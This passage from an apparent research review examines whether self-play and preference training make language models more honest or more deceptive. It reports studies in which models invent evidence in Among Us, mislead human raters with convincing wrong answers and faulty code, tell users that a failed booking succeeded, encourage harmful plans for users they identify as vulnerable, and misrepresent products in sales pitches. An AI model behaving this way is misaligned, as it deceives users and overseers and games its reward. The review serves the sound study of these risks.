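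A player can say anything in the discussion, so the first step is to reduce the possible statements to a short list. A language model plays games against itself and writes several different statements for each turn. Another model converts every statement into a vector that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups similar vectors. Each group counts as a single move, such as claiming to be the Seer or defending a teammate.

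This leaves a game small enough for Deep CFR, a version of counterfactual regret minimization that uses neural networks. The researchers then train Llama-3-8B to favor the kinds of statement the solver recommends, using Direct Preference Optimization, which makes preferred outputs more likely relative to rejected ones. The updated model writes new statements, and the process repeats. The solver considers every move on its list, even those the model rarely chooses, which addresses one of the problems with plain self-play.

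Xu and colleagues report that the agent improved with each round and won more often than four earlier Werewolf agents on both sides. These results are again against fixed opponents. Any equilibrium that the solver finds belongs to the simplified game, which treats two statements from the same group as interchangeable even though one might be convincing and the other absurd in a real discussion. Xu and colleagues also note that a player who has mastered a limited set of statements could be easy to exploit with a statement outside it.

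CFR's guarantee doesn't fully cover the simplified game, either. It applies to two-player zero-sum games, but the villagers in Werewolf are separate players who don't know which of the others are on their side. The solver may still find good strategies, though their exploitability would need measuring.

*Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) uses a solver to guide what a language model says. It defines the players, strategies and payoffs of a conversation so that standard algorithms can solve it as a game. In tests on scheduling meetings, trading fruit and debating, the guided dialogue was less exploitable and earned higher rewards than dialogue without a solver. Exploitability is more relevant to equilibrium than win rate is, but this result only compares two ways of generating dialogue. It doesn't show that the guided model was close to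 unexploitable by an opponent who could say anything.

### Measuring a language model exactly

Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) came closest to an exact measurement in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*. They gave Qwen3.5-9B random payoff tables for zero-sum games and asked it to give the probabilities with which each player should choose each move. A program then calculated the answer's exact exploitability. In one version of the training, this number was the only source of reward, so the model never saw a correct solution.

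| Size of game | Before training | After training on exploitability | After imitating solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 34% | 85% | 100% |
| 3 × 3 | 18% | 66% | 97% |
| 5 × 5 | 2% | 37% | 61% |
| 7 × 7 | 0% | 18% | 32% |

The percentages measure how often the best of four answers came close enough to equilibrium. The model trained only on the two smaller sizes, so something it learned carried over to larger games. But results varied widely between training runs, from 14% to 58% on 5 × 5 games. Counting only the first answer lowered the average for those games from 37% to 21%.

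Nie and colleagues also set a fairly loose standard for success. They divide the two players' combined exploitability by twice the range of payoffs and accept any result below 0.10. In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of +1 and −1, two strategies could meet this standard even if best-responding opponents gained a total of almost 0.4 per game against them.

The model proposes both players' strategies at once and gets a higher reward when neither is exploitable, so this training isn't self-play. Nie and colleagues chose this design partly because a simple form of self-play would have taught the model nothing. Suppose the software scores the same answer once as the first player's move and once as the second's, with rewards of r and −r. If GRPO puts both in the same group, their updates to the text cancel out. SPIRAL avoids this problem because its two players write different replies and have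 separate baselines.

A model can also state the right probabilities more easily than it can play by them. It might correctly say that a player should bluff with a jack one time in three, but then bluff every time it holds one. Xu and colleagues note that language models playing rock-paper-scissors tend to favor some moves over others. An exact test of self-play would therefore have to use the moves the model actually makes.

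Such a test would take little compute for SPIRAL's Kuhn poker model. If each prompt covers only the current hand, the model can face just 12 situations. Because it reasons before it moves, researchers would need to estimate its move probabilities from repeated samples. With 1,000 replies per situation, the standard error of each probability would be at most 1.6 percentage points. An error of that size in how often the second player bluffs with the jack would change its measured exploitability by about 0.005 of a chip. The test would take 12,000 replies, less than a quarter of the number of turns in a SPIRAL training run.

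## Does an opponent that learns make deception stop paying?

A trick increases a model's reward only while it fools the other player. In self-play, that player is a copy of the model that learns from the same games. As long as a trick works, the copy can get more reward by learning to recognize it, so it should find a counter about as fast as the deceiver improves. Each trick should then bring less reward, and the model might stop deceiving without anyone having to catch its lies.

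Results from Taboo give the argument some support. As Yao and colleagues improved their hand-written defenses, tricks worked less often and took longer. Games lasted about two turns when the attacker asked direct questions, and nearly five when a cautious defender faced an indirect attacker. In SPAG, which used training instead of hand-written strategies, defenders from later rounds were harder to beat.

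A made-up game shows what the argument does and doesn't imply. A speaker sees a hidden card and either lies or tells the truth about it. The listener either believes the speaker or gives up some reward to check the card. The table gives the speaker's reward, and the listener's reward is the negative of that.

| Speaker | Listener believes | Listener checks |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | +1 | −1 |
| Tells the truth | 0 | +1/2 |

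If the listener checks a fraction c of the time, a lie earns 1 − 2c points on average and the truth earns c/2, so lying is better by 1 − 2.5c. This advantage is one point against a listener who never checks, half a point against one who has learned to check 20% of the time, and zero at 40%.

### Some lies survive at equilibrium

At this game's equilibrium, the speaker still lies 20% of the time. If it lied less often, checking would reduce the listener's expected payoff, so the listener would check less and lying would again earn the speaker more than honesty. The listener's learning therefore removes the advantage of lying over honesty without eliminating lies. Similarly, a sound Kuhn poker player still bluffs some of the time when holding a jack.

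The equilibrium rate of lying depends on how much a pointless check reduces the listener's payoff. If the reduction is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the rate falls from 20% to about 5%. A learning opponent should therefore be best at discouraging lies that it can easily check. It has much less power over lies about private information, such as when a negotiator pretends to want objects it doesn't.

### People haven't trained against the finished model

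The copy learns to resist the model's tricks, but the people who later talk to the model don't get that practice. In the made-up game, an equilibrium listener checks 40% of the time, so 60% of lies succeed. A person who never checks would believe every lie. If the model could recognize such a person and lie every time, it would earn 1 point per exchange instead of 0.2.

Yao and colleagues tested how people cope with an unfamiliar attacker in Taboo. The attacker, a program, searched Reddit conversations for a post whose original reply contained the hidden word, then sent that post to the defender. The defenders were native English speakers. In 50 games they didn't know they were playing, and in another 50 they knew the rules.

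| Human defenders | Attacker wins | Defender wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the game | 60% | – | 40% |
| Aware of the game and its rules | 46% | 10% | 44% |

The second row is the better test of resistance, because people who don't know about the game have no reason to avoid a word. Even the informed players lost 23 games and won only five. The 14-point difference between the rows could easily be chance, and detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about 200 games in each setting.

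The same attack won only 37% and 29% of its games against two chatbots that had no defense. People may have done worse than the chatbots because they understood the conversation better. In one game with the hidden word "bull", the attacker sent posts about basketball, and the unaware human defender soon wrote about the Chicago Bulls.

This attacker didn't learn by self-play, and it didn't have to say anything false. The experiment shows that people are easy to steer in Taboo, but not that self-play makes a model better at steering them. That question is still open because Cheng and colleagues tested their self-play models against GPT-4 and one another, not people.

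Self-play has one advantage over training on human ratings, which can directly reward a model for misleading the raters. In self-play, a trick that works on people but not on the model's copy gets no reward. The danger comes from tricks that work on both, and from a general habit of deceiving whenever the listener seems unprepared.

Some evidence suggests that models deceive less when listeners are on their guard. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) had four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one "death room" that cost a point. Only one agent knew which room was which, and nobody told it to deceive the others. Across eight frontier models, the informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of runs, counting silence while others were at risk as deception. When the researchers told all four agents that one of them knew, deception fell sharply in six of the eight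 models. The announcement may have worked partly by reminding the informed agent to share what it knew. Models that are honest with wary copies of themselves may also still deceive unsuspecting people.

### Learning can stall or go in circles

The argument also holds only if the opponent keeps learning. If almost every game ends the same way, as in the stalled negotiations that DEPT tries to restart, the losing side rarely sees a counterstrategy succeed and has little to learn from. SPAG discards the losers' lines, so its defender can't learn directly from games in which it was tricked, only from those in which it guessed the word.

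Learning can also cycle in the lying game. When the speaker lies often, the listener learns to check, so the speaker learns to be honest. The listener then learns to stop checking, and lying can work again. The speaker's final honesty therefore depends on when training stops. If a run ended during an honest phase, the model would seem to have given up lying, but further training could bring the lies back.

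Models that adapt during play, without any training, don't reliably become honest either. *When Agents Lie* (2026) followed models through ten rounds of six games and measured how often they broke their commitments. Claude quickly became more honest in two of the games. GPT deceived at a high, steady rate from the start in one game, as did Llama in another, and in a third game GPT broke its commitments more often over time. With GPT, both sides kept deceiving while trust stayed low. Players who expect to be deceived may still have no reason to stop deceiving.

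### Accusations and invented evidence in Among Us

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't studied the possible harms of their method enough. They say it is unclear whether their models learned to cheat or bluff, and they urge developers to check self-play models as thoroughly as possible. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu and Xia, 2025) provides more direct evidence about what such training can teach.

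The researchers built a text version of Among Us in which four crewmates and one imposter move around a small grid of rooms. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting out the imposter. The imposter kills crewmates and wins once only one crewmate is left. When a player reports a body, everyone speaks twice, in messages of at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and then votes.

A win or loss says little about which message helped, so the researchers added two training signals. Between messages, the software asks each living crewmate whom it would vote for. The *listening loss* is

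L = −log π(q | history)

where q is a vote for the true imposter, so the loss falls as the crewmate becomes surer of the right answer. The *speaking reward* is

r = B_after − B_before

where B is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates give to q. Suppose three crewmates give the true imposter probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and a message changes these to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. A crewmate who sent that message earns 0.5. For an imposter, the sign is reversed, so it earns more by leading the crewmates away from the truth.

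The model had 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers kept one crewmate frozen during training because, when all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes developed a private convention of staying silent and voting out whoever spoke. This worked only until the imposter also learned to stay silent.

The untrained model won less than 20% of its games as the crew in the first stage, against an imposter that wasn't learning. The full method won about twice as often as reinforcement learning on the game's own rewards. Most of that improvement came from the listening loss, and the speaking reward added relatively little.

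The crewmates and imposters then trained against earlier versions of each other. After a few rounds, the crewmates' win rate against imposters trained specifically to beat them settled between 51% and 56%, depending on the run. This is a better test than playing a fixed opponent, and the result suggests that what the crewmates had learned was robust. But the imposters were small models too, and a stronger one might have found a weakness. The win rate also includes games decided by tasks and killings, so it doesn't show how often a lie succeeded.

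Both sides continued to deceive. Imposters copied the crewmates' way of talking and accused someone else, and crewmates who hadn't seen the murder sometimes believed them. Crewmates also made up evidence against the real imposter. In one game, a crewmate claimed that Red, the imposter, had killed Blue, although Blue was alive and spoke next. The group voted Red out.

The argument about learning opponents doesn't apply to these invented stories. A crewmate who believes a false story about the true imposter votes correctly and wins, so it has no reason to become more skeptical. The speaking reward is also the same for a convincing invention as for a true report. Sarkar and colleagues note that such small models may have trouble recalling what they saw, so some of the inventions could be mistakes. They still consider the behavior potentially dangerous outside the game and recommend training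 for truthfulness as well.

### Does game training change behavior elsewhere?

Sarkar and colleagues didn't test honesty outside the game. A limited search found no study that trained a model mainly by adversarial self-play and then compared its honesty outside the game with a matched control's. The closest study is *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026).

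The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on three hidden-role games, in which a majority tries to find the hidden players. The model first imitated winning turns by stronger models. It then played one seat, with frozen copies of the imitation-trained model as teammates and a fixed Gemma-3-27B as the opposing team. They tested it on those games and three new ones, against Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never faced. The table shows win rates over all six games.

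| Role and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden players, Gemma | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Finding hidden players, Qwen3.8 | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Staying hidden, Gemma | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Staying hidden, Qwen3.8 | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Reinforcement learning improved the model's detection by about 16 points against both Gemma and Qwen3.8. It improved hiding by 22.5 points against Gemma but not at all against Qwen3.8. The model had apparently learned to hide by exploiting Gemma's weaknesses as a detective, but to detect using evidence that is useful against any opponent. This result is encouraging for those who hope such games build resistance to manipulation.

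But Gemma wasn't learning, so the model didn't have to find tricks that would fool a better detective. He and colleagues also tried self-play, and after 40 updates that model won 68.6% of the training games against Gemma, which it had not faced before. Self-play might remove the tricks that work only on Gemma, or replace them with tricks that work more widely. Separate results for hiding and finding, against several unfamiliar opponents, would show which happened.

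He and colleagues also tested their models on AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news from a user. They report that the models shifted from outright falsehoods toward concealment and evasion. A user who asks about a product's defects could be misled either way, so this isn't clearly an improvement in honesty.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues found in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) that training can improve both detection and manipulation. When they rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for working out which team each player was on in Avalon, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. In another game, they rewarded models for drawing votes away from a hidden werewolf and toward an innocent player. The rate at which other players voted for the chosen target rose by 28.7% for DeepSeek-7B, but by only 2.1% for Qwen3-4B.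 The other players were fixed models that couldn't learn to resist. Zhang and colleagues warn that training against opponents that also learn could lead to escalation or cycles, and that success against language models doesn't show that the same tactics would work on people.

Training against an opponent that learns does seem to improve defense. *Chasing Moving Targets* trained a defender to refuse harmful requests while an attacker learned to disguise them. A defender trained on fixed attacks soon became almost perfect against those attacks but did poorly on unfamiliar ones. The defender trained by self-play improved more slowly but ended up more robust. However, this result covers only one kind of manipulation, and refusing a harmful request is a different skill from telling the truth.

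*Evolving Deception* (2026) supports the more pessimistic view. Agents that evolved their strategies solely to win drifted toward heavy deception, and deception carried over to new scenarios more easily than honesty. This may be compatible with the hiding results in He and colleagues' experiment, despite the apparent conflict, because the studies measured different things. A model may become more willing to deceive in general even if its particular tricks fail against a new opponent.

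*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) rates Solly, the Liar's Poker agent, as a minimal risk. Solly makes bids meant to create false beliefs, but it can only bid and challenge, and each game starts afresh. A language model doesn't have these limits, because it could write the same persuasive sentence to a user that it writes in Taboo or Werewolf.

### How to separate resistance from manipulation

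Both positions could be right about the same model, since one network usually learns both roles in self-play. To tell how much it learned of each, researchers would need to separately measure how well it resists deception, how well it deceives when asked, and how often it deceives without being asked.

A model that resists deception must still believe true statements. Suppose a model accepts 90% of true claims and rejects 30% of false ones before training, then accepts 40% and rejects 80% afterward. With equal numbers of true and false claims, it is right 60% of the time in both cases, so it has become more suspicious without becoming more accurate. Suspicion can also be harmful. In *Four Bridges*, agents that challenged an honest warning entered the death room twice as often as those that didn't.

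A test of willingness to deceive needs to avoid assigning a deceptive role, because a model that lies when told to play a werewolf is only following its instructions. It also needs to compare the trained model with the same model before training. Deception rates in *Four Bridges* ranged from 6% to 100% across the eight models, so comparing different models would reveal little about the effect of a game. A second control, trained for equally long on a cooperative game, would show whether any change came from competition or just from more training.

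Researchers could also train one copy only on the attacker's turns and another only on the defender's, each against an opponent that is also learning. If the defender became harder to fool and no more willing to deceive, developers could keep that copy and discard the attacker. There is reason to test the defender's honesty too, because the crewmates in Among Us invented evidence even though their side was trying to find the truth.

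## How does this differ from training against a fixed rater or reward model?

Developers usually train language models to give answers that people prefer, and in this kind of training only one side learns. The raters, or a reward model that stands in for them, stay the same while the language model learns to please them. If it finds a way to fool them, it can go on using it. In self-play, the opponent can earn more by learning to see through the trick. (Some preference methods also use an opponent that learns.)

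### Preference training, step by step

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers collect comparisons, in which the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person chooses the better one.

Next, the developers fit a reward model r to these choices. They usually assume that a difference in scores determines how often one answer beats another:

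P(y₀ beats y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)))

Here x is the prompt, and y₀ and y₁ are the two answers. An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit people's actual choices as closely as possible.

Finally, a policy-gradient method such as PPO trains the language model to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · E[KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))]

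where π_ref is the model as it was before this step. The penalty matters because the reward model has only seen comparisons between answers that π_ref might give. The further the new model moves from those, the less reliable the scores become.

Unlike the objective that Cheng and colleagues write down for Taboo, this one has only a maximum and no minimum, so preference training is ordinary optimization and not a game. That makes it more stable in one respect. If the model could set the probability of every answer separately, the problem would have exactly one solution, and small steps uphill would lead there instead of circling. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give the solution in this form:

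π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Magnetic mirror descent converges to a policy of the same form in zero-sum games. But in those games the payoff of a move depends on how the opponent plays, while the fixed reward r(x, y) stays the same whatever the model does.

### A reward for sounding confident

Suppose a model words half its answers cautiously and half confidently. A cautious answer is worth 1, while a confident one is worth 0.8 because it hides real doubts. But the reward model overvalues confident wording by 0.5, so it scores the confident answer 1.3.

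With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of a confident answer by e^(0.3/0.1), or about 20. After training, the model answers confidently 95% of the time. Its average score rises from 1.15 to 1.29, while the true value of its answers falls from 0.90 to 0.81. With a correct reward model, the same training would have reduced the share of confident answers to 12% and raised the true value to 0.98.

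More training doesn't help, since 95% is optimal under this reward model. A larger β would limit the damage, but it would also limit what the model could learn from an accurate reward model.

Now suppose the developers collect new comparisons and refit the reward model after each round, halving the error every time. The language model starts each round from its original state.

| Round | Overvaluation | Confident answers | Average score | Average true value |
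|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 95% | 1.29 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 62% | 1.03 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 32% | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 20% | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Between the second and third rounds, the error becomes smaller than the real disadvantage of confident wording, and the trick stops paying.

Retraining a reward model on new comparisons corrects a mistake only if the people making the comparisons notice it. If they overrate confident answers as much as the reward model does, the new data will repeat the mistake in every round. In Taboo, nobody has to notice that the defender was tricked into saying the target word, because the rules make it lose the game. A learning opponent therefore differs from a fixed rater in that it can change and it loses reward when it is fooled.

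### Rising scores and falling quality

Training against a fixed reward model almost always raises the score it gives, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Real quality rises only at first and then often declines. Early on, the language model improves mostly in ways that the reward model scores correctly. Later, the highest-scoring answers are increasingly ones that the reward model overrates.

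Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They would have needed a very large number of human judgments, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They fitted other reward models to its preferences, then optimized against those and checked the results with the gold model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

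R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data. The curve peaks and then falls back to zero at e times the peak's value of d. All the improvement is therefore gone once the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large as at the peak.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same curve fits methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, with GPT-4 judging quality.

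More comparisons help, but slowly. In a simplified model of the problem, Aouad and colleagues prove that the true gain can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K is larger than the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this limit, and only more data can. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data part of the limit by just 37%.

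Their experiments showed similarly slow growth. A 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the researchers fitted reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, growth proportional to log M fitted almost as well, but growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. The comparisons came from a model, so the result still needs testing with people.

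### Refreshing the reward model

Wolf and colleagues tested what happens when developers keep updating the reward model. They trained a 410-million-parameter language model for four rounds. In each round, the latest version answered 1,000 prompts twice, a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose the better answer to each prompt, and the researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model.

Over-optimization decreased from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained at the end in every variant.

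The reward model worked best when the researchers trained it on the comparisons from every round, but most of the benefit probably came from having more comparisons. When they mixed data from all rounds without increasing the total amount, the reward model did only slightly better than with the latest round's data alone. This is therefore only weak evidence for keeping old opponents, as the double oracle algorithm does.

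The language model also did best when it restarted from its original state in every round. If it continued from the previous round, it couldn't recover from earlier over-optimization, partly because its answers had become less varied and it rarely tried anything new. Self-play may have the same weakness. SPIRAL never resets its model, so a bad habit that worked against early opponents could remain after the opponents improve.

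The setup of these experiments favored refreshing the reward model. The gold model defined what counted as a good answer, so new comparisons always corrected the reward model's mistakes. Human raters can be fooled, so their comparisons may not always correct those mistakes.

### Raters who become easier to fool

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, LLaMA-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs.

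The researchers trained the first model against two reward models. One imitated people's judgments on this kind of question, and the other imitated the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For programming, the researchers counted a program as good if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because they had found that people checked programs mostly by writing a few simple tests.

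After training, 35 people judged the answers and 10 computer science and electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. Their approval rate rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but the models' accuracy barely improved.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after | All judgments wrong, before | All judgments wrong, after |
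|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test the student wrote but 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's attempt.

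The problem was the gap between the reward and actual correctness. The raters weren't getting careless, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Reinforcement learning itself wasn't the cause either, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

The models learned to exploit a proxy with similar weaknesses, and the same tricks worked on these raters even though the models had never trained against them. Fresh comparisons from the same raters, under the same time limits, would have rewarded many of the same mistakes. Raters with more time might have done better, but Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit.

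### Training on users' approval

A chatbot's users can also supply the reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They collected new conversations in every round, but the users' habits never changed, so the model was still training against a fixed target.

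In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for the user and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to react badly if the model mentioned it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist, and some rewarded it for encouraging harmful plans, such as taking drugs. The model learned to encourage such plans within a few rounds.

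Even when only 2% of the users in the therapy setting rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from background information in the prompt. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Ordinary training can therefore produce the worst case from the lying game, a model that recognizes who won't check, though these users were simulated by other language models.

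They also tried two ways of preventing the harm. Adding safety data helped little in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Removing conversations that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful often worked better. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about completed bookings. But the model then learned to talk users out of booking at all. The filter was worse at catching this, and it didn't learn to catch it better.

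### Competing for an audience that doesn't learn

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used a set-up that looks more like self-play. A model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, two campaign statements for the same candidate or two social media posts about the same news story. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred, and the model trained on the winner. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table shows how often GPT-4o found harmful content before and after training with that version.

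| Harmful content | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populism in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

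The rate rose in nine of the ten cases, although the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou report the largest change as a 188.6% increase in disinformation, which is about 32 more posts out of 1,024.

It's less certain that the audience's choices caused the increase. After the simpler version of the training, Qwen's sales pitches won only 50.08% of contests against the untrained model's, yet misrepresentation still rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Fine-tuning alone may have made the model less truthful. A control trained on randomly chosen pitches would help separate the two effects.

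El and Zou also showed 925 pairs of Llama's pitches to people, who preferred the trained model's version 56.2% of the time. The sales skill therefore carried over to people. False claims probably weren't the main reason, because the checker found misrepresentation in only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches.

Competition between two copies doesn't protect anyone outside the contest. In Taboo, the player who might be fooled is one of the two competitors and loses if that happens. In El and Zou's sales contest, both competitors are sellers, and the customers can't learn from being fooled or lose anything by it. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, a detail missing from the product description. The customers saw only the pitches, so even a customer who could learn couldn't have checked the claim.

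An opponent in a game can also be fixed, as Gemini was in Liu and colleagues' poker experiment. The difference therefore depends on whether the other side can adapt during training, rather than on whether it is a rater or an opponent.

### What the rules of a game leave out

The program that judges Taboo isn't influenced by flattery and doesn't rely on the model's beliefs. Cheng and colleagues warn that when a model judges its own answers, training can strengthen its mistakes.

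But the rules decide only who won. A Taboo attacker that makes up a historical event to steer the conversation gets the same reward for winning as one that mentions a real event. If an honest reply and a dishonest one win equally often, the formula for the best solution keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in π_ref. The reward therefore doesn't train the model to be more honest, and without a KL penalty its honesty could drift either way.

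Each comparison by a rater provides up to one bit of information about what that person prefers. The 150,000 self-play games in SPAG provide none, because the model wrote both sides and a program chose the winner. The only information about people comes from the designers' rules and word list, and from the model's earlier training. Human raters can object to cruelty or bad advice even if nobody thought to write a rule against it.

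Rules can have loopholes too, as when negotiators learned to submit each other's shares. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs using a fixed rule rather than a reward model, and the model still learned to write faulty programs that looked right. Winning at poker is only a stand-in for better reasoning, as SPIRAL's collapse without separate baselines showed.

Reaching equilibrium also wouldn't make a policy good for people outside the game. Arumugam and colleagues give the example of a cartel, which can be stable while it harms everyone who must buy from it. They also describe two purchasing agents that work for different companies and gradually settle on a way of dividing prices. Both companies benefit, and consumers pay more. Neither agent would gain by changing its behavior alone. The agents' rewards don't reflect the higher prices because the consumers aren't players. Raters could at least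 mark such behavior as bad if they saw it.

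## Is preference training by self-play the same thing?

Preference training can also be set up as a game between two copies of a model. Both copies answer the same prompt, and a judge picks the winning answer. Much of the theory for games like poker applies here too. But unlike in Taboo, winning depends on the judge's preference, and the judge is usually a model fitted to people's choices.

### One objective, three methods

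Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed training language models toward the equilibrium of this game. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that one model playing against itself is enough to find it. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, turned the idea into a fairly simple training method. All three look for

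π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that the judge prefers an answer from π to one from π′, averaged over prompts. The two players' chances of winning add up to 1, so subtracting one-half from each makes the game zero-sum. Every policy wins half its contests against a copy of itself. An equilibrium policy is therefore one that no other policy beats more than half the time.

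The judge is typically a *preference model*, which takes two answers together as input and estimates how often a randomly chosen person would prefer the first. A reward model instead scores each answer separately, so if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C, even though people's choices don't always follow this pattern.

### When preferences go in a circle

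Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. People prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time.

If the developers compare each pair equally often, the usual way of fitting a reward model ranks the answers by their total wins. A gets 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, C gets 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, and B gets 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. The best-fitting scores are about 0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B. These scores wrongly imply that people would prefer A to C and C to B. A model trained on them with a weak KL penalty would answer A nearly every time, and a rival that always answered C would beat it 60% of the time.

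The equilibrium is to answer A and B one time in six each, and C two times in three. The table shows how often each answer wins against each of the three answers and against this mixture.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5/6 + 0.9/6 + 0.4 · 2/3 = 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1/6 + 0.5/6 + 0.6 · 2/3 = 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6/6 + 0.4/6 + 0.5 · 2/3 = 0.5 |

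No single answer wins more than half the time against the mixture, so no combination of answers can either. C gets the largest share because A beats B so heavily. A rival that answered B to beat C would usually lose whenever the model answered A.

It's less clear that users would be better off, because each user gets one answer, with no rival answer competing against it. The equilibrium protects against the strongest possible rival, but it doesn't necessarily please the most people. Against an alternative drawn evenly from the three, a model that always answers A wins 60% of the time, while the equilibrium mixture wins only 50%. The mixture also gives one user in six B, the answer with the fewest total wins.

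Swamy and colleagues defend mixing as a way to avoid leaving a large group of people consistently dissatisfied. Munos and colleagues add that mixing is more stable. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size have different preferences among three answers. A tiny change in group sizes can make a reward-trained model switch entirely from one answer to another, but it barely changes the equilibrium probabilities.

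A group's preferences can form a cycle even if every individual is consistent. Suppose 40% of people rank the answers A, B, C, 20% rank them B, C, A, and 40% rank them C, A, B. Then 80% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Consistent people alone can't produce the worked example, which includes a 90% preference. A consistent person can agree with at most two of the three majority preferences, so if everyone were consistent, the three percentages would add up to at most 200%. In the worked example they add up to 210%, so at least 10% of people must have circular preferences.

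How much this matters in practice is uncertain. Munos and colleagues used PaLM 2, a large language model, to compare 14 versions of a summarization model. It preferred one version to each of the other 13, so that version was not part of any cycle, although averages over many prompts could hide cycles on individual prompts. If a single reward function explains people's choices, the equilibrium is the policy that maximizes that reward, as Swamy and colleagues point out. The game then has the same solution as ordinary preference training with an accurate reward model.

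### Making winning answers more likely

Wu and colleagues start from a classic rule for learning in games:

π_(t+1)(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t | x))

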